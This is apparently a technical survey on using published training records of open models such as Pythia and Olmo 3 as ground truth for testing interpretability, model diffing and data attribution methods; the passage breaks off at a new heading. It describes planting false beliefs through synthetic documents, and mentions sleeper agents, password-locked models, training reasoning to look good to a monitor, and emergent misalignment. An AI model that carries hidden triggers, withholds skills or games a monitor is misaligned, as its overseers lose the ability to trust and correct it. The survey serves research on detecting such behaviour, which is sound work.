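# Using documented training histories as ground truth for testing alignment and interpretability methods

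## Planted behaviors, recorded training histories and open models

A large language model learns its behavior from training data. Developers do not specify that behavior line by line, so researchers in two fields try to find out afterwards what a model has learned. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intended, and interpretability researchers study its activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing text. Both groups have developed methods that they claim uncover hidden behaviors or the training examples behind them. Testing such a method requires ground truth, an independently known answer to score its output against.

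Ordinary commercial models don't come with a documented training history. If a method indicates that a chatbot secretly favors some political party, nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a real discovery or a plausible false alarm. A result of "nothing found" is no easier to judge, since the model may have no hidden behavior or the method may have missed something.

Researchers usually get around this problem by deliberately training a model to have a chosen behavior, so that they know the correct answer when they test methods on it. A model trained this way is a planted model, though many researchers call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology laboratories.

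### A planted belief about cakes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to treat as true the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They started from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including reasons and consequences. A language model used this to list document types, such as textbooks and news articles, and then to propose individual documents, write them in full, and criticize and revise them. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a short marker before each synthetic document kept the model from bringing up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

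The team then tested whether the planting had worked. They asked models for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The answers should differ from the usual ones if cakes bake at 450°F. The team also told models that their fine-tuning had contained something false. Of 24 planted facts, most of the plausible ones held up under these tests. Facts that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. For example, a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Even planted answers therefore need checking, because a model can acquire a different behavior from the one researchers meant to plant.

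Once the planting holds, scoring is simple. The researchers already own the answer key, the list of differences or causes that the test counts as correct. For a cake model it is literally a list. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which grades how much planted content a method can recover, includes these items:

- preheat the oven to 450°F
- use butter straight from the freezer
- add a quarter cup of vanilla extract
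- pour boiling water into the final batter

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, automated the grading. One language model, the investigator, receives the output of an interpretability method and can question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then describes what it infers the fine-tuning was about, without seeing the training data. A second language model, given the true objective and a rubric, grades the description from 1 to 5. For planted false facts, a 1 means nothing in the description was right, a 2 means it named the core topic, and higher grades require specific details of the planted facts. In one run on a small model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, the investigator described technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms, and got a 3.

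This precision explains why researchers still use the recipe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies it with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 document ideas. A model with a planted behavior also serves as a positive control, a test case with a known cause that shows whether a method can work at all. If a method cannot detect the training on cakes, there is little reason to trust it on harder cases. Success is weaker evidence, because training on a single narrow subject can leave traces in the activations that are far easier to read than those of ordinary chat training.

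The alternative to planting a behavior for the test is to look up the answer in a record of the model's ordinary training. An answer obtained this way is called natural ground truth. Some developers publish such records, which include the data, data order, code, settings and checkpoints. Candidates for this kind of test include open model suites with released data, pairs of models from before and after a public chat-training recipe, student models trained on the outputs of a known teacher, and the many fine-tuned models on public hubs. None of these comes with an answer key, so the tester has to derive one from the record, which supports some answers much better than others.

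Two families of methods need such tests most. One is training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given behavior. An attribution is a counterfactual claim about how the behavior would have changed if some of the data had been left out or altered, so a training document's resemblance to the output is weak evidence for it.

Model diffing compares two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, to find what changed. The comparison can cover their outputs, activations or both.

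### From raw text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and what a training record can contain depends on those stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage in *Olmo 3*.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. Mid-training continues this process on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected for mathematics, code and question answering. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) gives the split of the training budget between these two stages as about 99% to 1%. Olmo 3 then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size,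 to accustom it to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Because the model learns from the difference between the two, a complete training record needs to include both. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can assign the reward by checking the final answer. The published data for RL are mostly prompts, while the text the model learns from is what it generates during the run.

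A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. With a checkpoint from the end of each stage, a tester who finds a behavior missing after SFT and present after DPO can date its appearance to the DPO stage. The stages overlap in content, though. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages, so the Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. An answer key that attributes every assistant-like trait to post-training will therefore be wrong.

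### Open weights and full release

Developers of most models described as open publish much less than this. An open-weight release lets anyone download and run the finished model. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) place GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and most other leading open systems in this class, because their developers have withheld, or only partly documented, the pretraining text, the code that prepared it and the complete recipe. Researchers can use interpretability methods on an open-weight model, but they mostly have to guess its training history. Heineman lists six parts of a fully open model: weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code to reproduce the training, and documentation with analysis.

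Among releases that go further, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) remains the most exact about pretraining. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public text collection called the Pile, then trained the same eight sizes on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They saved 154 checkpoints per model: one at the start, ten in the first 512 steps, and the rest about every 2.1 billion tokens. A script rebuilds the sequence of training batches, so researchers can look up which data a model was trained on at any step.

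The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens, but each model trained on about 300 billion, so some documents in the published dataset may not have been used to train the standard models. A tester who had only the dataset could include texts in the ground truth that the model was never trained on. Ettinger and colleagues address a related problem for Olmo 3 by publishing both the pools of cleaned text they drew from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining) and the mixes, the tokens they actually used.

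OLMo 2, Ai2's previous generation of models, has checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, according to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository. Ai2 ran the second stage of the 7B model's training three times, each with a different random seed and therefore a different data order, and then averaged the resulting weights, so no single sequence of batches produced the released model.

Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in 2024, supplies the datasets and code for post-training only. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data Meta has not published. Instella-MoE (2026) comes from a team working on AMD hardware. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters). Its developers list one checkpoint for each of six training stages, so it is better suited to comparing stages than to studying change within one.

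| Release | Training data | Data order | Checkpoints | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Pretraining (its only stage) | Exact, batch by batch | 154 per model | Yes |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO and RL; none for the Llama base | Unconfirmed | After SFT, DPO and RL | Post-training only |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO, RL | Seeds and settings; order file unconfirmed | Every 1,000 steps or fewer for base models; final chat models | Yes |
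| Olmo 3 (2025) | All stages; the post-training sets carry the name Dolci | Unconfirmed | Within and after stages | Yes |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | Mixtures for each stage | Unconfirmed | One per stage, six in all | Yes |

The records in the table are weakest on data order. Ai2 published an index file that gives the order directly for its first OLMo 7B model, but a tester should confirm that an equivalent exists for later releases before designing an experiment that depends on it. The Pythia models are small by present standards. They are also base models with no chat training, so they cannot help with questions about post-training.

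### What to call the test models

The vocabulary for all this is unsettled. In 2026 Francis Rhys Ward proposed dividing model organisms into three types according to their purpose.

Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique. Ward's examples include password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears. Researchers hope that a technique that works on these models will also work on the real case, which is presumably easier.

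Natural model organisms show how a realistic training process could go wrong. Researchers change a normal pipeline in a plausible way, such as by rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observe the results. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as harmful medical advice makes a model behave badly in general, is another example.

Constructed model organisms have the property of interest because someone trained it into them directly, using methods that no developer would use on a product. Ward puts models trained on false facts in this class, so the cake model is a constructed one.

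The cake model doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Its makers used the constructed approach, but other researchers use it to test techniques, which is the purpose of a worst-case organism, even though nobody designed it to be hard. One commenter objected more generally to the worst-case reasoning, arguing that a model organism can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. The objection seems right, and it applies especially to any planted model that is easier to interpret than a real case.

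Another reply proposed a class that Ward had left out: models with one piece of training removed. These include helpful-only models, which were never trained to refuse harmful requests, and models that went through reinforcement learning without the other post-training stages. The reply called them "knockouts", the geneticists' term for animals with a disabled gene. A response in the same exchange said that such models already count as natural, since their purpose is to understand training pipelines. A follow-up essay supported a separate class for knockouts and proposed new names for all the classes. "Model organism" would cover only models from real, undisturbed pipelines, such as Google's Gemma series. "Knockout" or "ablation" would cover models whose makers changed the training and then looked for the effects, such as Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930. Models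 with deliberately introduced behaviors would be called "trait models" or "pathology models".

The essay's distinction is the more useful one for choosing test cases because it depends on what the makers decided in advance. The maker of a trait model chooses a behavior and works toward it, while the maker of a knockout chooses a change in training and has to find out what it does. Natural ground truth is narrower than Ward's natural class, which includes deliberate changes to a pipeline if they are realistic. Knockouts are a borderline case. Ettinger and colleagues released a family of them, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. They chose and documented exactly which stages to leave out, but they did not choose the resulting behavior.

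## What a training record establishes and what it leaves open

Ai2 chose and published the data for every stage of Olmo 3's training, but it did not choose most of what the model learned from that data. The same is true of any model with a documented training history. A tester who has the record knows exactly which data, algorithm and starting point produced the model's behavior, but still has to work out what the model learned.

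Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Training is a function from starting weights, data and a seed to final weights:

θ = T(θ₀, D, s)

Here T is the training code and settings, θ₀ is the starting weights, D is the dataset, and s is the seed, which fixes random choices such as the data order. The starting weights are random in pretraining, while a DPO run starts from the SFT checkpoint. A behavior is a measurement m(θ) of the trained model, such as the share of 100 harmful requests it refuses. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) sets up the attribution problem in much the same way.

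A good training record contains every input to the training process, but it doesn't list the measurements that could be made on the resulting model. Anyone can run a measurement on the released weights once someone has thought of it, but "what the model learned" also includes the results of measurements nobody has thought of.

Reading the data doesn't solve this problem. A team from the interpretability company Goodfire, quoted by Ai2, describes a preference dataset as effectively a program for the model whose instructions nobody can simply inspect and debug. Goodfire ran DPO on Llama models with Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had built carefully. The models' general performance improved, but they became less resistant to certain harmful requests, which was presumably unintended.

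The formula is only approximate. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image-generation model 24 times with the same starting weights, data order and training noise. The runs differed only in the order in which several GPUs added numbers, which affects rounding. The final weights still differed by about 5–6% of their norm, and by 33% in one run. Rerunning a published recipe may therefore produce a model that is similar to the released one but not identical.

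### Five questions about a trained model

People who say a model's training is "known" can mean several things, some much harder to find out than others.

| Question | What a tester needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Was this example in the data? | The record alone |
| What did the whole dataset change, on average over seeds? | Repeated training runs |
| What did one subset contribute? | Retraining without it, and often without combinations of subsets |
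| By what internal mechanism does the model produce the behavior? | Experiments on the model's activations; the record has no answer |
| Is the list of changes complete? | No known procedure settles this |

If the developer published the data the model actually trained on, a search can show whether a given text was in it. Attribution depends on this check. Ai2 says that a study using Olmo 3 to estimate which kinds of writing support which abilities is valid only if the researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents. It is harder to establish whether the data contained the same fact in a paraphrase or another language.

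**The average effect of the dataset.** With checkpoints from before and after a stage, a tester can measure m(T(θ₀, D, s)) − m(θ₀) for the one seed the developer used, but measuring the average over seeds requires more runs. Seeds can matter a good deal. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), pairs of image classifiers that differed only in seed disagreed on about 8.5% of predictions. Broad patterns can vary less. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the kinds of data that contributed most at each point in training were largely the same across reruns of the Pythia models with different seeds. One 410-million-parameter run looked quite different, apparently because its training had failed, and an average that included it would not describe either that run or the normal ones.

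Averages also hide changes in spread. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely moved the mean prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. An average may also be the wrong target. Standard attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, according to *MAGIC* (2025), whereas someone auditing a released model usually wants to know how that particular model would have turned out with different data. Answering that requires holding θ₀ and s fixed and changing only the data.

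**The contribution of a subset.** For a subset S, the usual definition is the difference between training with it and training without it:

m(T(θ₀, D, s)) − m(T(θ₀, D without S, s))

Only retraining measures this directly, and the tester also has to decide whether to replace S or just remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows how much this choice can matter. The team fine-tuned a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with responses written by a newer Gemini model. The fine-tuned model's responses often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, either the Gemini response or Olmo's original response mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

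A behavior can also be caused by something missing from the training data, and an answer key made of training documents cannot include that kind of cause. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), models trained to reject false claims also rejected some true ones. Removing examples of rejection reduced the problem, and so did adding examples in which the model accepts true claims.

Two networks can give the same answers through different internal mechanisms, and a dataset doesn't determine which one training will produce. Retraining shows which data mattered, but not what the weights do with the input. A tester can investigate that by altering activations and observing how the behavior changes, but such experiments are so similar to the interpretability methods under test that they don't work well as an independent check.

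Each test covers only one measurement or a batch of them, so a model that shows no change on a thousand tests may still show one on the next. Any list of changes derived from a training record is therefore partial, which affects how a tester should score a method.

### Scoring against an incomplete answer key

Suppose a method compares a base model with its chat version and reports 10 differences. The tester has used the training record to write an answer key with 5 differences, and the method found 4 of them. Recall, the share of the key that the method found, is 4/5, or 80%. Precision, the share of the method's reports that are correct, appears to be 4/10, or 40%.

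The other 6 reports aren't in the key, but they could still be correct. Until someone checks them, precision could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If checks confirm 3 of them, precision is 7/10, or 70%.

Adding the 3 confirmed differences to the key inflates recall. The key then has 8 entries, and the method found 7 of them, or 88%. But the 3 new entries all came from the method's own reports, so they were bound to count as found. If the two models actually differ in 20 ways, recall is 35%, and the tester can't determine that total from the record.

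An incomplete key also favors methods that report few differences. A second method that reported only 5 differences, 4 of them in the key, would score 80% on both measures and appear better than the first, even though it found 4 real differences and the first found 7.

The obvious remedy is to check the leftover reports, but this takes a lot of work. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes that ground truth is rarely available for model diffing and that checking by human experts doesn't scale. It proposes testing whether a reported difference predicts the models' behavior on new data, whether it is interesting, and whether it is neither too narrow nor too broad. Breadth also affects the count. "The chat model uses more formatting" is one difference, while "more bold text, more headings and more bullet points" is three, so both scores depend partly on how people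 worded the key and the reports.

### When either of two sources is enough

Attributing a behavior to particular training data can be hard even when the tester can retrain as often as they like. Suppose a dataset contains two sources, A and B, and either one is enough to produce the behavior. Removing only A or only B leaves the behavior unchanged, while removing both ends it.

Suppose sources A and B can each produce a behavior alone, and no other source contributes to it. Leave-one-out attribution scores each source by how much the behavior changes when only that source is removed, so A and B both score 0. Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. The first source added produces the behavior and gets 1, and the second gets 0. Each source comes first in one of the two orders, so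 each averages ½.

This seems more sensible, but the ½ is less informative than it looks. Compare three situations, where each number is the strength of the behavior after training on the sources named:

| Situation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out score, each | Shapley score, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each source adds half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
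| Only the two together work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley scores are the same in all three rows because two of the conditions that define the Shapley value require it. The scores must add up to the total effect, and equally effective sources must get equal scores. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four of the defining conditions, including these two. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first row's game, with two identical models in place of data sources, to prove that Shapley scores cannot detect redundancy.

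Leave-one-out separates the three rows, but it also gives 0 to a source unrelated to the behavior. That is a serious flaw if money depends on the scores. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes a case in which two copyright owners have nearly identical data, so removing either owner's work would make little difference.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) works out the general case. In its simplest model, examples fall into groups, and training on any one member of a group has the same effect as training on the whole group. Leave-one-out then gives exactly 0 to every example in a group of two or more, while the Shapley score is the group's value divided by its size. In a group of 1,000 near-duplicates with a total value of 1, each gets a Shapley score of 0.001. Copying an example therefore changes how credit is divided.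 Adding a second copy of B to the example above changes the Shapley scores to ⅓ for A and ⅔ for the two copies of B together, though the trained model behaves as before. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to this on the grounds that a copy adds no information.

With two sources, the best answer key is the four training outcomes in the table row, which make either summary score unnecessary. But each added source doubles the number of runs, so 20 sources would take more than a million. Testers can try only a few combinations with real datasets, which also contain many kinds of redundancy besides duplicates. Google DeepMind notes that attribution by removal is poorly suited to behaviors that any large enough subset of the data would cause.

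### Taught and elicited behaviors

Almost any subset of the training examples may be enough to produce a behavior if the model was already capable of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes teaching a capability, which adds new structure to the weights, from eliciting one, which brings out structure that was already there. The two cases can look identical before training, because a model with a hidden capability and a model without it may both score zero on a test. When training elicits a behavior, the most precise answer to which examples caused it may be "nearly any of them". For instance, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee) reports that training an Olmo 3 model on coding problems alone brought out its habit of presenting both sides of an argument.

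Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue against using the training method to decide whether post-training created a capability or elicited an existing one, with SFT treated as imitation and RL as discovery. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Rare responses can become common this way, but a response with a probability of zero stays at zero. SFT can add new capabilities if the example responses come from a stronger model.

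Li and Liu's criterion is whether the base model could already produce the behavior within a finite budget of samples and search. This is a useful definition, but the answer depends on the budget. A response with a 1 in 1,000 chance per sample has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10 samples and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. A tester who calls a behavior "new in post-training" should state how much sampling and search they used to look for it in the base model.

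Donoway and colleagues offer a measure with no such search. Before each update, the model predicts the next training label, and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode that label given the prediction. Excess description length is the sum of these losses minus what the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on test data. If the loss in a run of 1,000 examples drops from 1 bit to 0.1 after 10 examples and stays there, the EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If it falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 over the whole run, the EDL is about 450 bits. The first pattern looks more like elicitation but doesn't prove it, because learning the expected answer format also causes an early drop in loss. A tester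 can calculate the EDL from training logs and a test set, so it is well suited to recorded training.

Many behaviors are probably a mixture of the two. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on game records that included replies to check, but gave the models no training signal on those replies. When more than one reply was legal, the legal move that the model gave the highest probability was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. But the model had not learned that check limits which moves are legal. A 64-million-parameter model put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check.

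The researchers then restored the missing signal. The first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model needs to learn the skill, moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignore the check. The ranking of the legal replies didn't change. So the models learned the restriction from the replies to check, having already learned which replies were good from the rest of the games. Starting from the same checkpoints, they needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a made-up rule of equal difficulty, which suggests that they had a head start on this skill in particular.

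There is similar evidence for Olmo 3. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the shortest program they could find that made a checkpoint do well at a task, counting any extra data or weights as part of the program. They could get strong performance from the pretrained model but not from random starting weights. Reaching the performance plateau with the pretrained model typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude.

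### Every ranking has a top

Attribution methods usually rank training examples by how much they supposedly contributed to a behavior. The top examples often look convincing, but even a bad method will rank some example first for any behavior. OLMo 2's DPO data contain 378,341 preference pairs. If a method assigned them random scores from a normal distribution, the highest would still be expected to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Someone who reads the top 20 pairs with the behavior already in mind will probably find a few that seem to fit.

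A study that tracked Olmo 3's values through post-training points out that if the highest-scoring pair in a ranking favors complying with a harmful request, the lowest-scoring pair may favor refusing it, and the scores don't explain why the pairs favoring refusal were outweighed. An explanation would have to account for how many pairs were on each side, what the model was inclined to do beforehand and how it generalizes, none of which is a property of a single example.

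A ranking becomes evidence once someone acts on it and compares the result with a control. The usual test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the behavior falls more than it does after removing the same number of random examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, got a large reduction this way for one unwanted behavior in OLMo 2, whereas Rosser and Lee mostly did no better than random removal. As the example with sources A and B shows, a failed removal may mean either that the method picked the wrong examples or that it picked real causes that had plenty of substitutes.

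### What planting specifies better

A planted model avoids several of these difficulties because its maker controls the comparison. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers altered a small part of the SFT and DPO data to teach a model an undesirable trait, then tried various interventions to remove it. They also had a model trained on the unaltered data, so they knew that a fully successful intervention would return the trait to that model's level. The difference between the two models also shows what the planted subset contributed, at least for the seeds the researchers ran. With natural ground truth, the tester must first guess which subset to leave out and then train a comparison model without it.

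Planting a behavior also gives the tester a measurement m that somebody chose in advance, but the behavior's measured strength still depends on which prompts the tester uses. The traits in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for example, often showed up at different rates on two sets of prompts.

The training record is less clear about what else the planting changed. Emergent misalignment is the extreme case, where fine-tuning on narrow bad advice leads to general bad behavior. An answer key that listed only the narrow advice would count a correct report of the general behavior as a false alarm. Milder side effects are probably common. The investigator got only a 3 for describing a cake model's training as technical culinary instruction, but it may have detected a real change in style that came from the synthetic documents, which the rubric gave no points for.

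Planting a false belief in a model also doesn't show which documents caused it. The synthetic documents about cakes all supported the same false claim, so removing any one of them would almost certainly have changed nothing. The model's makers know which dataset planted the belief, but they are no better able than Ai2 to tell which documents in it were responsible.

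## Pretraining runs that differ in one recorded way

Measuring how part of a dataset affects a model's behavior requires training the model again without that part. A few developers have already trained and published sets of two or more models that are alike except for one change to the training data. If the models in a set behave differently, that change is the likely cause, provided that the difference is larger than it would be between two runs on identical data.

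### Pythia with and without near-duplicates

Pythia's standard and deduplicated models form eight pairs of this kind, one at each size. Biderman and colleagues found near-duplicates using MinHash, a technique that estimates how much text two documents share, with a similarity threshold of 0.87. Removing the near-duplicates left 207 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens.

The Pythia team found no clear benefit to performance from training on deduplicated text, although earlier work had suggested that models trained this way perform better and memorize less. The table shows the deduplicated model's accuracy minus the standard model's, in percentage points, at the end of training. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun or blank refers to, and ARC-Easy consists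 of school science questions.

| Size | LAMBADA | PIQA | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | +0.7 | +0.3 | −3.6 | +1.1 |
| 160M | +1.4 | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| 410M | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 1B | +1.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| 1.4B | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| 2.8B | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 6.9B | +1.6 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| 12B | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.6 |

The deduplicated model scores higher on LAMBADA in all eight pairs. If deduplication made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. But the pairs aren't independent, because models of every size trained on the same data in the same order, and LAMBADA stands out partly because it is the most consistent of several tasks. "No clear benefit" still seems a fair description, perhaps with a small gain on this one task.

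The paired models' training data also differs in more than duplication. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 90% of the standard Pile but almost one and a half passes over the deduplicated version. The deduplicated models therefore trained on the duplicated text less often and on everything else more often. The balance of sources probably changed too, since the Pile deliberately repeats some of its subsets. Biderman and colleagues suggest that this may be why their result differs from earlier ones.

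Earlier checkpoints remove one of these complications. After 93,000 of the 143,000 training steps, every model had trained on about 195 billion tokens, and no deduplicated model had begun its second pass. The deduplicated models were then ahead on LAMBADA at seven sizes and level at 2.8B. Their average lead was 1.6 points, which the second pass can't have produced. By the end of training, the lead was 0.9 points.

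### Swapping pronouns late in training

For a cleaner comparison, Biderman and colleagues also resumed training the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of training) before the end. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated this over the last 63 billion tokens (21%). They restored the optimizer's saved state along with the weights, so the pronouns were the only intended difference between each new model and the original.

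Two benchmarks were used to measure gender bias. In the first, an adapted version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence with two occupations, such as one in which a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotyped choices, so 0.5 means no bias. The second, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence.

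Scores on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs fell at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites. The drop on CrowS-Pairs was clearest in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Accuracy on LAMBADA barely fell.

The team's explanations for the two results are hard to reconcile. For WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotyping because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. For CrowS-Pairs, they suggest that larger models learn biases more strongly. An answer key for this experiment should therefore name the measurement ("the WinoBias score falls") and avoid the word "bias" by itself.

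A falling WinoBias score is also ambiguous. A model that had come to prefer "her" everywhere would score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, even if it still associated librarians with women. That preference alone wouldn't explain the 6.9B model's score, which fell below 0.5, so something more seems to have changed in that model.

### How much identical recipes vary

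All these comparisons use only one run per condition. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeated runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. They did retrain the whole suite after making small corrections to the settings, and they say that their findings held up. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs that differ only in their seed.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. They kept the settings and corpus (the standard Pile) the same but varied the seeds, which changed the starting weights and how documents were packed into batches. For the 160M model, they also released runs that changed only the starting weights or only the data order.

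Overall accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5, which means two models would give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. A diffing method that compares the outputs of any two small Pythia models will therefore find many real differences that don't come from the training data.

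Some runs also fail. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in training loss and became outliers in accuracy, while none of the 40 runs at other sizes were outliers. If one run in five fails, a comparison of two runs will include at least one failure 36% of the time. Testers can check the training log for spikes. The failed runs could also be recognized from their weight statistics, which departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy dropped.

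Scores on measures of gender bias, including CrowS-Pairs, varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks, which have too few questions or badly written ones, than to real differences between the models. This makes the pronoun results less certain, especially those for CrowS-Pairs.

The pronoun-swapped models share most of their training with the originals, so they should vary less than models trained separately from the start. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives some idea of how much less. It reports three repeats of the last 10% of a 1.6B model's training, on different data. The average score on ten tasks stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, although ARC-Easy scores ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. Repeating the last part of training on unaltered text, then running the two bias tests on the resulting models,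 would give the pronoun experiment a proper baseline.

### Comparing a data effect with seed noise

The 6.9B Pythia model scored 75.2% on PIQA, and its counterpart trained on deduplicated data scored 76.0%. To tell whether the data caused this 0.8-point gap, we would need to know how much two runs on the same data differ.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Their final PIQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. For the difference between two single runs, the standard deviation is larger:

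√2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.55 points

The gap is 0.8 / 0.55, or about 1.45 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, two runs on identical data would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so this pair alone is weak evidence that deduplication helps on PIQA.

With n runs on each corpus, the standard error of the difference is 0.39 × √(2/n). Three runs each would reduce it to 0.32, and an average gap of 0.8 points would then be 2.5 standard errors. For a true effect of 0.3 points to reach two standard errors, each corpus would need about 14 runs. Pythia's 6.9B model took 33,500 GPU hours to train, so 28 runs at that size would take more than 900,000 GPU hours.

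This calculation is probably optimistic, because its noise estimate comes from models trained on a different corpus with a fixed data order. Noise also depends on the benchmark. In the same ten runs, the standard deviation was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems.

The error bars that usually accompany benchmark scores don't measure how much scores vary between training runs. The Pythia team's error bar of about ±1 point for PIQA, for example, reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, used reruns with new seeds as its control condition and found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. But Madaan and colleagues found that seed variation was generally well below the 95% confidence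 interval from the test questions. Testers therefore have to measure seed noise in their own setup.

### Twenty-five corpora

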